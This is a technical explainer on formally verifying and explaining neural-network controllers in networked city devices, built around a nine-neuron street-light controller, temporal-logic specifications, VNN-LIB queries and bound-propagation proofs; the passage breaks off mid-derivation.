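# Formal verification and explanation of neural-network controllers in networked city devices

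## Learned controllers in city devices, and what it means to verify or explain one

Street lights, traffic signals, building climate systems and small robots all read sensors and respond to the readings. An engineer can write the rules for responding by hand or use a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the device does well at its task. Training saves the work of writing rules, but it leaves no written account of what the device will do. Formal verification and explanation are two ways of finding out how it behaves. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Explanation gives people an understandable account of why the network produces its outputs.

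Researchers call such a device an embodied agent. It has sensors, actuators (parts that act on the world, such as a lamp switch or a motor) and a controller. *A Reference Model for IoT Embodied Agents Controlled by Neural Networks* (Nascimento, Cowan and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition that requires that some states of the surroundings can change the state of the device and that some states of the device can change the surroundings. (IoT is the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects that exchange data over a network.) A street light with a light sensor meets this definition because dusk changes the sensor's reading and the lamp, once on, changes the brightness of the street. Its controller is learned if it is a neural network, trained or evolved, that turns sensor readings into actions, but not if it is a timer that switches the lamp on at six o'clock.

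AI already sets signal timings on some streets in Beijing. *Beijing Daily* (北京日报) reported in *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) that a "large model" in Haidian district uses roadside sensors to estimate traffic flow and queue lengths at 19 junctions. The model can produce about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, and it lengthens a congested green phase by 1 to 15 seconds. At 13 of the junctions, average speed rose by about 21% and the congestion index fell by about 19%. A second system runs 62 junctions in Chaoyang district and coordinates neighbouring signals so that upstream lights release traffic in batches. Delay at the main junctions there fell by more than 15% on average, according to *Beijing Daily*'s *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). Neither article gives the architecture of the models.

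These figures describe traffic only during the period when it was measured. They don't show whether some unusual combination of camera readings could make the system hold one road at red far too long. Research on signal control has a similar gap. Many studies use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that many of these studies train and test the controller on the same or nearly the same traffic patterns. Good results in such tests are weak evidence of how the controller would handle other traffic.

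### A reference model of the device

Proving anything about a device first requires specifying its parts and which of them can change. Nascimento and colleagues do this with a statechart, a diagram of states and transitions in which a state can contain other states and several states can be active at once.

Their model splits the agent into configuration and behaviour. Configuration covers the body and the controller. The body is a list of sensors and actuators, each either enabled or disabled. The controller has one input neuron for each enabled sensor, one output neuron for each enabled actuator, and weighted connections between neurons. Behaviour is a loop of perception, decision and effect, in which the device reads its sensors, runs the network and sets its actuators.

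The environment consists of variables outside the agent, such as brightness and time. Their values determine the context, such as day or night. The environment and the agent can each change, or "perturb", the other. The last component, task evaluation, uses the state of the environment to compute a score for the whole group of devices. The score depends on the context because the same energy use is less justified by day than by night.

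A poor score sends the agent back to configuration by one of two transitions. "Adjust" changes only the network's connections, by enabling, disabling or reweighting them. "Reconfigure" restarts the whole process, including the configuration of the body. The difference matters for verification because a street light keeps the same sensors after "adjust", although its network computes a different function of them, but may lose its motion sensor after "reconfigure". A requirement that mentions motion would then no longer refer to any input of the network.

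The model is a high-level description that constrains the network very little. Its decision part contains a state for running the neural network, but nothing in the diagram limits the network's output. Nascimento and colleagues left methods for explaining and verifying the agents to future work. Nascimento's earlier doctoral thesis, *Self-Configurable IoT Embedded Agents controlled by Neural Networks* (2019), had also named formal verification based on the statecharts as a future goal.

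### A street light with nine neurons

The same research group had already built a controller small enough to check by hand. In *Engineering Cooperative Smart Things based on Embodied Cognition*, Nascimento and Lucena (2017) used a simulation to evolve a neural network that controls street lights, then ran it on three small physical prototypes.

The simulated neighbourhood has 18 street lights joined by 34 edges. Ten people start from any of four departure points and walk to one of two destinations. A person can move only if both the current and the next position have some light, and walks slowly where the light is partial. During each run 20% of the lamps fail. A genetic algorithm searches for the weights: it keeps a pool of candidate weight sets, runs the simulation with each, and builds new candidates from the better ones. The score, or fitness, of a candidate is

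fitness = 1.0 × pPeople − 0.6 × pTrip − 0.4 × pEnergy

Here pPeople is the percentage of people who complete their routes. pTrip is total walking time as a percentage of 1.5 × simulation time × number of people. pEnergy is total energy use, radio included, as a percentage of 1.1 × simulation time × number of lights. The formula has no term for individual lamps. A light that stays dark on a corner where nobody happens to walk saves energy and so raises the score, which is one reason a high fitness does not replace a stated requirement.

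Each light has four inputs:

- p, whether its radio receiver was switched on in the previous cycle (0 or 1)
- l, ambient light (0, 0.5 or 1)
- m, motion (0 or 1)
- r, the signal received from a neighbouring light (0, 0.5 or 1)

*An IoT Analytics Embodied Agent Model based on Context-Aware Machine Learning* (Nascimento, Alencar and colleagues, 2018) uses an ambient-light scale on which 0 is night, 0.5 is late afternoon and 1 is morning. Two hidden neurons connect the four inputs to three outputs, making nine nodes in total. The outputs are a signal to transmit, a decision whether to listen in the next cycle, and the lamp setting, which is off, dim or on. From here on, "lit" means dim or on.

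Nascimento and Lucena logged the simulated lights and extracted rules from the logs to see what evolution had produced. Their paper prints four of the rules as examples. The last column below is not in the paper and comes from running each rule's inputs through the printed weights.

| Situation | p | l | m | r | Signal sent | Listen next | Lamp | Lamp value L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
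| Half-light, no motion | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | off | 0.393 |
| Half-light, motion | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | dim | 0.471 |
| Dark, receiver off, no motion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | no | off | 0.343 |
| Dark, signal received, no motion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | yes | dim | 0.402 |

The part of the network that controls the lamp takes five lines. The hidden neurons first form two weighted sums:

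z0 = 1.2p − 0.8l + 1.6m − 0.5r

z1 = 1.6p − 0.8l + 1.5m − 0.3r

Each sum then passes through a squashing function, with the sign as Nascimento and Lucena print it:

h0 = 1/(1 + e^z0) and h1 = 1/(1 + e^z1)

The output neuron combines the two hidden values and squashes the result again:

y = 1.7h0 − 0.4h1

L = 1/(1 + e^y)

For half-light without motion, z0 = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and z1 = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. That gives h0 ≈ 0.310 and h1 ≈ 0.231, so y ≈ 0.434 and L ≈ 0.393. Motion adds 1.6 to z0 and 1.5 to z1, which moves both hidden values towards zero and raises the lamp value to 0.471.

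The program on the device compares L with two thresholds. The lamp is on above the higher threshold, dim between the two, and off otherwise. Nascimento and Lucena don't print either threshold, but their log shows the lamp off at 0.393 and dim at 0.402, so the off/dim threshold must lie roughly between those values. Any value in that range reproduces all four logged lamp decisions, provided the dim/on threshold is at least 0.471. The range is inferred from four log entries and is slightly uncertain because the weights are printed to only one decimal place. If the weight printed as 1.7 were actually 1.75, the lamp value for half-light without motion would drop from 0.393 to 0.389, a shift of more than 40% of the range's width.

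The 2017 paper also writes the squashing function with e^z instead of the usual e^−z. Nascimento's thesis uses the usual form with the same weights. The lamp decisions can stay exactly the same after the sign is changed, with the off/dim threshold moved to between about 0.704 and 0.711. Changing the sign replaces each hidden value h by 1 − h and y by 1.3 − y, and after the final squashing, the inputs keep the same order from lowest lamp value to highest.

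The lamp output is safer to reason about than the others. A single cut-off fits the logged transmissions, but the listening output is harder to interpret. The three cases logged as "listen" have values of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.59, and the one logged as "do not listen" has a value of 0.69. A cut-off reproduces those decisions only if low values mean "listen", the opposite of the lamp's convention, and reversing the sign does not help. The device's program may treat low values as "listen", but the code for that step is not published.

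Each of the three physical prototypes was an Arduino, a cheap hobby microcontroller, with a motion sensor, a light sensor, a radio and two LEDs standing in for the lamp. One had a broken lamp. Nascimento and Lucena report that the prototypes behaved much like the simulated lights, but that they could not ensure that a light received its signal from the nearest neighbour, and that the devices, unlike those in the simulator, ran on separate clocks. They also tried the evolved weights in a second simulated neighbourhood, with a different map and a different number of lights, and the lighting kept working well. These results are encouraging, but they come from testing rather than formal verification.

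### Proofs, tests and explanations

A specification states precisely what the device must or must not do, and under which conditions. For neural networks it usually has two parts, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The annual contest for verification programs uses this format, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The wish "Light the street when somebody comes" becomes a specification when it is rewritten as "If l = 0 and m = 1, then the lamp is lit, whatever p and r are." The specification is narrower than the wish because it refers to a motion sensor reading instead of a person.

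Verification means proving that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. A single input or run that violates the specification, called a counterexample, is enough to refute it. For example, the table contains a counterexample to the specification "if m = 0, the lamp is off", because the lamp is dim when it is dark, the received signal is 0.5, and there is no motion.

Counterexamples are useful in practice because anyone can check one by running the network once. The contest relies on this when two programs disagree. Ladner and colleagues explain that the program reporting a violation must supply the input, and the organisers then run the network on it. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, and "unknown" earns none. Because a false proof is worse than no proof, a wrong answer loses 150 points.

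In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a verification program, or verifier, can return true, false or unknown for a property. It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true. A sound verifier will therefore never return true for "if m = 0, the lamp is off" if the lamp can be on when m = 0.

Authors define completeness in different ways. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns true for every true property. By that definition, a program that always answers "true" is complete, though useless. A stronger, more helpful definition requires the verifier, given enough time, to always either prove or refute the property. This can be easy for a tiny network like the street light's. The input values listed above give 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, and a program that runs the network on all of them is sound and complete, rounding errors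 aside. If a sensor can deliver any value between 0 and 1, the combinations can no longer be listed, and the verifier has to reason about whole regions of inputs at a time.

Many verifiers do that by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. Suppose the off/dim threshold is 0.40 and the verifier establishes only that L lies between 0.38 and 0.48. The lamp may be lit for every input in the region, but the verifier cannot prove it from this bound. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explanations that come with proofs, calls this result a "don't know" state, which is possible because the verifier is sound but not complete. Over-approximation can also cause false alarms. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes how an approximate verifier may report a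 counterexample that satisfies the specification when run through the actual network.

A test, by contrast, examines particular runs. *Testing Self-Organizing Multiagent Systems* (2019) describes how the street-light group drew up functional tests from diagrams of what the lights should do. One test in Nascimento's thesis checks the function "switch the light on" by looking for three log entries in order: the light receives the network's command, switches its lamp on, and detects the brightness. When Nascimento deliberately made some lamps go dark, the third entry never appeared and the test correctly failed. A proof about the network would have missed this fault, because the lamp was broken but the network's output was correct.

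The test cannot show what happens in runs that nobody made. The device's program sets r to 0 whenever the receiver is off, so only 24 of the 36 input combinations can occur. The four printed rules cover four of those, while a proof over all inputs also covers the other twenty.

A post-hoc explanation is an account, written after training, of a network's decisions. Nascimento and Lucena draw one from the logged rules: a working light comes on when it detects a person or receives a signal of 0.5. This is far easier to understand than eight hidden-layer weights, but it may be wrong. An explanation can match every logged decision and still misdescribe cases outside the log, or give the wrong cause for those in it. Its fidelity, which is how closely it agrees with what the network does, needs to be checked separately. A proof such as the list of 36 results would settle whether the lamp is lit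 in the dark when there is motion, but it would not explain why.

Real devices are harder to verify or explain than a nine-neuron function on paper, for three reasons. First, their surroundings change. When the simulation had no broken lamps, evolution produced lights that switched their receivers off to save energy, but once some lamps failed, it produced lights that kept them on. Second, sensors differ and fail, so two lights with identical weights can act differently on the same street if one has a dirty light sensor. Third, the devices affect one another. Each light's signal is an input to the next, so a property that holds for each light alone may not hold for the whole street.

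## Writing the specification and the assumptions about the surroundings

No verifier can check whether a street light meets the goal "people should not walk in the dark", because the goal doesn't specify what counts as dark, how near the person has to be or how quickly the lamp must respond. Somebody has to settle these points before a proof can start, and each decision leaves out part of the original goal.

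The training score doesn't determine what the specification should require. The street lights' fitness formula adds up its three terms, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. With ten people in the simulation, one person who never arrives lowers the score by 10 points, and cutting pEnergy by 25 percentage points raises it by 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. If walking times are equal, weights that strand one person can therefore score the same as weights that strand nobody but use more energy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in robotics, where reward functions carry no guarantees and a robot can earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted.

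### Two properties and an assumption

For the nine-neuron street light, the wish can become two properties, the first of them already familiar:

- **P1 (dark):** if l = 0 and m = 1, the lamp is lit.
- **P2 (dusk):** if l = 0.5 and m = 1, the lamp is lit.

Both must hold for every combination of p and r that can occur. Assumption A limits those combinations:

- **A:** if p = 0, then r = 0.

Under A, a light that is not listening receives no signal. Because the device's own program enforces this, A is more dependable than an assumption about weather or pedestrians. However, in the code that Nascimento and Lucena print, the routine that collects the inputs stores the signal as "receivedSignal", while the network reads a variable called "wirelessReceiver". A holds only if the full program gives these two variables the same value.

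The two properties cover only part of the wish. The prototype's motion sensor detects people up to 7 metres away, so neither property applies to somebody standing 10 metres away. The properties also do not cover a broken lamp or guarantee more than dim light.

### One decision or a whole run

P1 and P2 are input-output properties, because each concerns a single calculation by the network. Many other requirements concern what happens over time. An avoid property rules out a bad state, such as two conflicting streams of traffic having green together. A reach property requires the system to get to a good state, such as a delivery robot arriving at its charger. A reach-avoid property combines the two, for example by requiring the robot to get to its charger without entering an occupied room on the way.

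Temporal logic gives such requirements an exact form by adding operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Manganaris and colleagues use the example of an agent that must keep returning to two offices, never enter a conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. A finite recording can show that the agent violated the conference-room requirement, but not the break-room requirement, because the agent might still visit the break room after the recording ends. Requirements for devices therefore usually need deadlines.

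Signal temporal logic (STL) supplies them. Its formulas start from comparisons between a measured quantity and a number. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which concerns translating plain language into STL, gives a grammar that amounts to this:

φ ::= f(x) ≥ c | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | φ → φ | G[a,b] φ | F[a,b] φ | φ U[a,b] φ

The comparison can also use <, ≤, = or >. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "implies". The other three operators look ahead from the current time t:

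- G[a,b] φ ("always"): φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some moment in that window, and φ holds until then.

Suppose a city wants the pavement under a lamp to reach 10 lux, a unit of illumination, within two seconds of any motion at night. Over a short test, the formula is

G[0,4] (m ≥ 0.5 → F[0,2] E ≥ 10)

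where E is the illumination in lux. The readings below are invented, one per second.

| Second | m | E | Highest E from now to 2 s later | Does the implication hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | yes, no motion |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 14 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 14 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 14 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 13 | not needed | not needed |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | not needed | not needed |

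The implication holds at seconds 0 to 4, so the formula holds. If the city shortens the deadline to one second, the formula fails at second 1, because the light has reached only 6 lux by second 2.

In STL, robustness measures how comfortably a run passes. In *NL2SpaTiaL* (2025), a comparison's score is its distance from the threshold. "And" and "always" take the lowest score among their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest. At second 1, the lighting part scores 12 − 10 = 2, a margin of 2 lux. The whole formula scores only 0.5 because at second 0 it holds only because m is 0.5 below its threshold. That margin is not in lux, so anyone comparing designs by robustness first needs to put the signals on comparable scales.

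The formula covers four seconds but needs six seconds of readings, because its nested windows have upper limits of four and two seconds. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STL-GO*, call the span of time needed to decide a formula its horizon, and find where it ends by adding the upper limits of nested windows. When the record is too short, Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO*, count "eventually" as false if its window runs past the last step. They define "always φ" as "not eventually not φ", so "always" is true in that case. Under this convention, "the lamp stays lit for ten seconds" is true of a five-second plan in which the lamp is dark throughout.

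A requirement in plain language can leave the choice between G and F unclear. *ClarifySTL* (2026), which presents an interactive tool for clarifying requirements before translating them, uses the example of a car requirement that whenever speed exceeds 45 m/s, "the engine speed should remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". "Remain" suggests G[0,4], while "within" suggests F[0,4]. If the engine stays above 2700 rpm for the first three seconds, it violates the first reading but may satisfy the second. A better translator can't resolve this alone, because only the engineer knows which reading was intended.

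### Requirements over many places

City rules rarely concern one device. In *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities*, Ma, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 numerical requirements from the laws, codes and standards of more than 70 cities. Of these, 801 named a type of place, such as schools or parks, 650 involved a distance, and 519 concerned a total, count, average, maximum or minimum over an area. In 657, the text gave no time, which usually means the requirement always applies.

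By the team's count, STL can express 18.4% of the requirements, and two earlier spatial extensions, SSTL and STREL, can each express 43.1%. The team's own language, spatial-aggregation signal temporal logic (SaSTL), can express 95%. The comparison favors SaSTL because the team designed it after studying these same requirements, but plain STL is clearly a poor fit for city rules.

SaSTL adds two operators. Aggregation computes the average, sum, maximum or minimum of a reading over a set of places. Counting checks a formula at each place, records 1 where it holds and 0 where it fails, and then aggregates those results. The average of the ones and zeros is the share of places that comply. "At least 90% of lamps within 200 m are lit" becomes

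C_avg over ([0, 200 m], Lamp) of (lit) ≥ 0.9

where the bracket selects every place labelled "Lamp" at a distance of 0 to 200 metres.

Small choices in such a formula change its meaning:

- **The comparison sign.** Ma and colleagues translate "at least 90% of the streets" with "> 0.9". If 18 of 20 streets comply, the sentence is true and the formula false.
- **The order of operators.** Suppose ten lamps go dark in turn, one minute each. At every moment 90% are lit, so "always, 90% are lit" holds. "90% are always lit" fails badly, because no lamp stays lit for the full ten minutes.
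- **Missing readings.** SaSTL treats a formula as true at a place where the reading is undefined. A lamp whose brightness sensor reports nothing would count as lit.
- **The measure of distance.** The user can choose straight lines or routes along streets, and a lamp across a canal may be near by one and far by the other.

A 90% rule also allows all the dark lamps to be on one block. STL-GO, a language Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, can rule that out. It describes a group of devices by several graphs at once, such as one for radio links, one for sensing and one for distance, and counts how many of a device's neighbours satisfy a formula. A city could require that every lamp always has at least one lit neighbour. The graphs can have one-way links, which suits radios, since one light may receive signals from another that can't receive its own. In 2026, Paul and colleagues extended the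 work from checking such formulas to planning robot movements that satisfy them. Their planner is central and needs surroundings that change in a known, deterministic way, which is rarely true of streets with pedestrians.

Formulas over several devices also assume that the devices' clocks agree, because the standard meaning of STL measures all signals against one global time (*Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, 2026). The street-light prototypes ran on separate clocks. If a second device with a clock one second fast had recorded the illumination in the trace above, the 12 lux would appear at second 4 instead of second 3, and the same events would violate the formula.

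### From metres and lux to network inputs

People write requirements in physical units, but networks usually receive rescaled numbers. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the physical quantities with proofs about the rescaled numbers. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The requirement, which includes its assumptions, is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

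Proving this requires a condition on the controller. Let x be the current sensor reading and y the previous one, both in metres from the centre of the road. If both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then the controller's output plus 2x − y must lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The 3.25 is half the road's width plus the largest sensor error. The program converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, so the limits on the readings become 0.09375 and 0.90625. A traffic engineer can check 3.25 against the road but would struggle to spot a typing error in 0.09375.

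In the Vehicle language, the engineer writes the controller's condition in metres and specifies how to convert metres to the network's units. The compiler produces queries for a verifier, a training penalty, and a statement for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. The verifier accepts only linear constraints and cannot handle conditions that mix "for every" with "there exists". In Agda, the team proved the road requirement from the controller's condition, one time step at a time.

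The street light also has an embedding gap. Its code calls a function that converts the light sensor's signal into l, but Nascimento and Lucena don't show that function. P1 begins at l = 0, and readers can't tell from the published material how many lux that is.

VNN-LIB, the format that verifiers read, is lower-level than Vehicle. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, and the verifier searches for an input that fits. Here is P2 with assumption A in VNN-LIB 2.0, without the opening version line. The off/dim threshold is 0.40, which is within the range consistent with the logs.

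```
(declare-network light
  (declare-input  X real [4])        ; p, l, m, r
  (declare-output Y real [3]))       ; signal, listen, lamp

(assert (or (== X[0] 0.0) (== X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (== X[1] 0.5))               ; dusk
(assert (== X[2] 1.0))               ; motion
(assert (or (== X[3] 0.0) (== X[3] 0.5) (== X[3] 1.0)))
(assert (or (== X[0] 1.0) (== X[3] 0.0)))   ; assumption A
(assert (<= Y[2] 0.40))              ; lamp off
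```

If no input satisfies every line, P2 is proved.

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no network declarations. It assumed a single network with one input and one output, and it could not specify the number type. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds support for several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, and access to values in hidden layers. A query can now declare two copies of the street-light network and link the signal sent by one to the signal received by the other, or compare a network with its retrained version. Users of version 1.0 had to merge such networks into one file first, so they verified a different file from the one they installed.

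The word "real" in the query lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers although the device rounds, on the understanding that the result may be unsound for that reason. Writing "float32" instead makes the query cover 32-bit arithmetic, including rounding. Version 2.0 also has a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning, which the team checked in Agda. Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 verification contest came in the new format, although some tools fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered unfamiliar constructs. The format still has no operators for time, so an engineer who wants to specify "within two seconds" must write out the steps one by one or use another tool.

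### Choosing the scope, and spotting a bad specification

P1 and P2 cover only the exact values l = 0 and l = 0.5, so neither applies if a replacement sensor can return 0.3. Widening the condition to every l from 0 to 0.5 covers such readings, but the proof may then fail because of a reading that the sensor never gives. Similarly, a longer horizon catches faults that develop slowly but makes the proof harder.

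The engineer must also choose between a worst-case requirement and a probabilistic one. The car's requirement is worst-case, so it no longer holds if a single gust exceeds the limit. Where no firm limit exists, a probability may be the honest choice. Paul and colleagues note that in random surroundings a plan can have at best a high probability of success. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) treats each run as one outcome of a random process. But a figure such as "lit on 99% of nights" depends on which nights the engineer sampled, and data collected in summer may be useless for December.

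A specification can also hold only because its condition never arises. If nobody walks past during a test, "motion implies light" holds whatever the lamp does. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The standard example in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) is a rule that every request gets an acknowledgement, which holds in any system that never makes a request. A practical remedy, from *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), is to check separately whether the "if" part ever came true and flag the runs in which it didn't.

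A device can satisfy other specifications without doing anything useful. A traffic signal that always shows red to everyone meets the requirement never to give green to conflicting streams. A street light with its lamp permanently on satisfies both P1 and P2. The engineer can rule out such a lamp by adding a requirement such as "if l = 1, the lamp is off". The evolved network violates this requirement. With p = 1, l = 1, m = 1 and r = 0, the lamp value is 0.459, so the lamp is lit in full daylight when somebody passes. The engineer can retrain the network or limit the requirement to daylight without motion.

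Added requirements can also contradict each other. "If l = 1, the lamp is off" and "if m = 1, the lamp is lit" conflict when someone walks past in daylight. This conflict is easy to spot, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficiently checking a set of STL requirements for consistency as an open problem.

A missing assumption is harder to notice, because the specification looks complete without it. If the query above lacks the line for assumption A, the verifier can return p = 0, l = 0.5, m = 1, r = 1. The lamp value there is about 0.392, below the lowest threshold that fits the logs, so the lamp stays off and P2 fails. The device's code, as described, never produces that input, so the omission causes a false alarm, which somebody will investigate. An assumption that the proof uses but nobody wrote down, such as a working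 motion sensor, is dangerous because no runtime monitor will detect when it stops being true.

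## Checking the network on its own

Open-loop verification proves a property of a network's outputs over a set of inputs, without modelling the effects of those outputs. For the street light, it can prove that the network outputs a command to light the lamp whenever it receives certain readings, but not that the pavement gets brighter, because that also depends on the lamp and the street.

P1 and P2 each cover so few inputs that running the network on all of them shows whether the property holds. Each property fixes l and m, which leaves two values of p and three of r.

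| p | r | L in the dark (P1) | L at dusk (P2) | Possible under assumption A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.427 | yes |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.410 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.418 | 0.392 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.471 | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.463 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.453 | yes |

Every value in the dark column is above the range of possible off/dim thresholds, about 0.393 to 0.402, so P1 holds even without assumption A. The lowest value is 0.418, at p = 0 and r = 1, where z0 = 1.1, z1 = 1.2, h0 ≈ 0.250, h1 ≈ 0.231 and y ≈ 0.332.

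P2 fails without A because the value at p = 0 and r = 1 is too low. A removes that row and the one above it, leaving 0.427 as the lowest value, so P2 holds. Both proofs apply to the network with the weights that Nascimento and Lucena print.

Suppose a new radio reports signal strength as any number from 0 to 1. Many verifiers work with ranges instead of yes/no values, so let p also vary from 0 to 1. P1 now covers infinitely many inputs, so we need a different method to prove it.

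### Exact encodings

Researchers developed most of these methods for ReLU neurons, which are simpler than the street light's neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. A verifier can describe a network of these neurons exactly with linear constraints and one either/or choice per neuron.

One way to do this is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. The formula contains the precondition, the network's equations and the opposite of the postcondition. Each ReLU neuron with output h contributes

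(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z).

The solver sets each neuron to on or off, checks whether the resulting linear constraints are consistent, and backtracks if they aren't. Any solution it finds contains a counterexample to the property, and if it rules out every combination, the property is proved. The verifier NeuralSAT improves on this with clause learning, a standard technique in SMT solvers. If it finds that neuron 3 can't be on while neuron 8 is off, it records this and never tries that combination again.

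Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) describes the same choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, four inequalities suffice:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − ℓ(1 − δ).

When δ = 1, h = z, and when δ = 0, h = 0. A neuron needs no δ if the bounds on z show that it stays on one side of zero, so good bounds shrink the problem before the solver starts.

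SMT and MILP are both complete for ReLU networks, but they can take a very long time. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is in NP because fixing each neuron as on or off makes the network a linear function, and linear programming can then quickly check whether a counterexample exists that is consistent with those choices.

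It is also at least as hard as everything else in NP, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of three-part "or" statements can all be true. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built this way, with one input per logical variable. One possible construction represents the statement "x1 or not x2 or x3" with the neuron ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), which outputs 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so with inputs of 0 or 1 it reaches 1 only when every statement is true. Fractional inputs could bring it to 1 even when the statements can't all be true, so two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up, and the specification requires it to be at most 0. Deciding whether any input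 meets the specification therefore decides whether the statements can all be true.

NP-completeness is a statement about the worst case. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles in that benchmark, which have up to 100 variables.

The street light's squashing function contains e^z and has no straight pieces, so neither encoding can represent it exactly, and a verifier has to use bounds instead.

### Bounds on what the network can do

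Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It pushes a range for each input through the network one layer at a time. For P1, with l = 0, m = 1, and p and r anywhere from 0 to 1, it goes like this:

- z0 = 1.6 + 1.2p − 0.5r lies between 1.1 and 2.8.
- z1 = 1.5 + 1.6p − 0.3r lies between 1.2 and 3.1.
- The squashing function falls as its input rises, so h0 lies between 0.057 and 0.250, and h1 between 0.043 and 0.231.
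- The largest possible y pairs the highest h0 with the lowest h1, which gives about 0.407.
- L is therefore at least 0.3996.

That bound narrowly fails to prove P1 with the threshold at 0.40. It is correct, but it combines two values that can't occur together, since h0 reaches 0.250 only when p = 0 and h1 drops to 0.043 only when p = 1. The intervals don't record that both neurons take the same p as input.

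Linear relaxation keeps every bound as a formula in the inputs by enclosing each curved function between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the version used in CROWN, the family of methods behind the verifier in their title. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left. This takes about as much computation as a gradient, the routine step in training a network.

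On the ranges above, the squashing function curves upwards. A line joining two points on the curve therefore lies above it between them, and a tangent lies below it. To bound y from above, the verifier needs an upper line for h0, whose weight is positive, and a lower line for h1, whose weight is negative:

h0 ≤ 0.250 − 0.113(z0 − 1.1)

h1 ≥ 0.104 − 0.093(z1 − 2.15)

The tangent here touches the curve in the middle of z1's range. Substituting both lines into y = 1.7h0 − 0.4h1, and then writing z0 and z1 in terms of p and r, gives

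y ≤ 0.262 − 0.171p + 0.085r.

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0 and r = 1, where it equals 0.347. So L is at least 0.414, which proves P1 for every p and r in the box, wherever the threshold lies in its range. The true minimum is 0.418, so the straight-line bound is only 0.004 too low, compared with about 0.018 for the interval bound.

For a ReLU neuron whose z can have either sign, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph. If z lies between −1 and 3, that line is 0.75(z + 1). The MILP inequalities give the same upper bound if δ may take fractional values. The lower line can be αz, where any α from 0 to 1 gives valid bounds. Some values give tighter bounds than others, so alpha-beta-CROWN, whose "alpha" refers to these slopes, searches for good ones by gradient ascent.

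A single pass with either method is sound but incomplete.

### Branch and bound

If the bound for a region is too loose to be conclusive, branch and bound splits the region into smaller ones and bounds each separately. These bounds are tighter because a curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range.

The street light offers a good case in the property "more motion never lowers L". Let all four inputs range from 0 to 1. L falls as y rises, so it is enough to show that the slope of y with respect to m is never positive. Write a = h0(1 − h0) and b = h1(1 − h1). The chain rule gives

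dy/dm = −1.7 × 1.6a + 0.4 × 1.5b = −2.72a + 0.6b.

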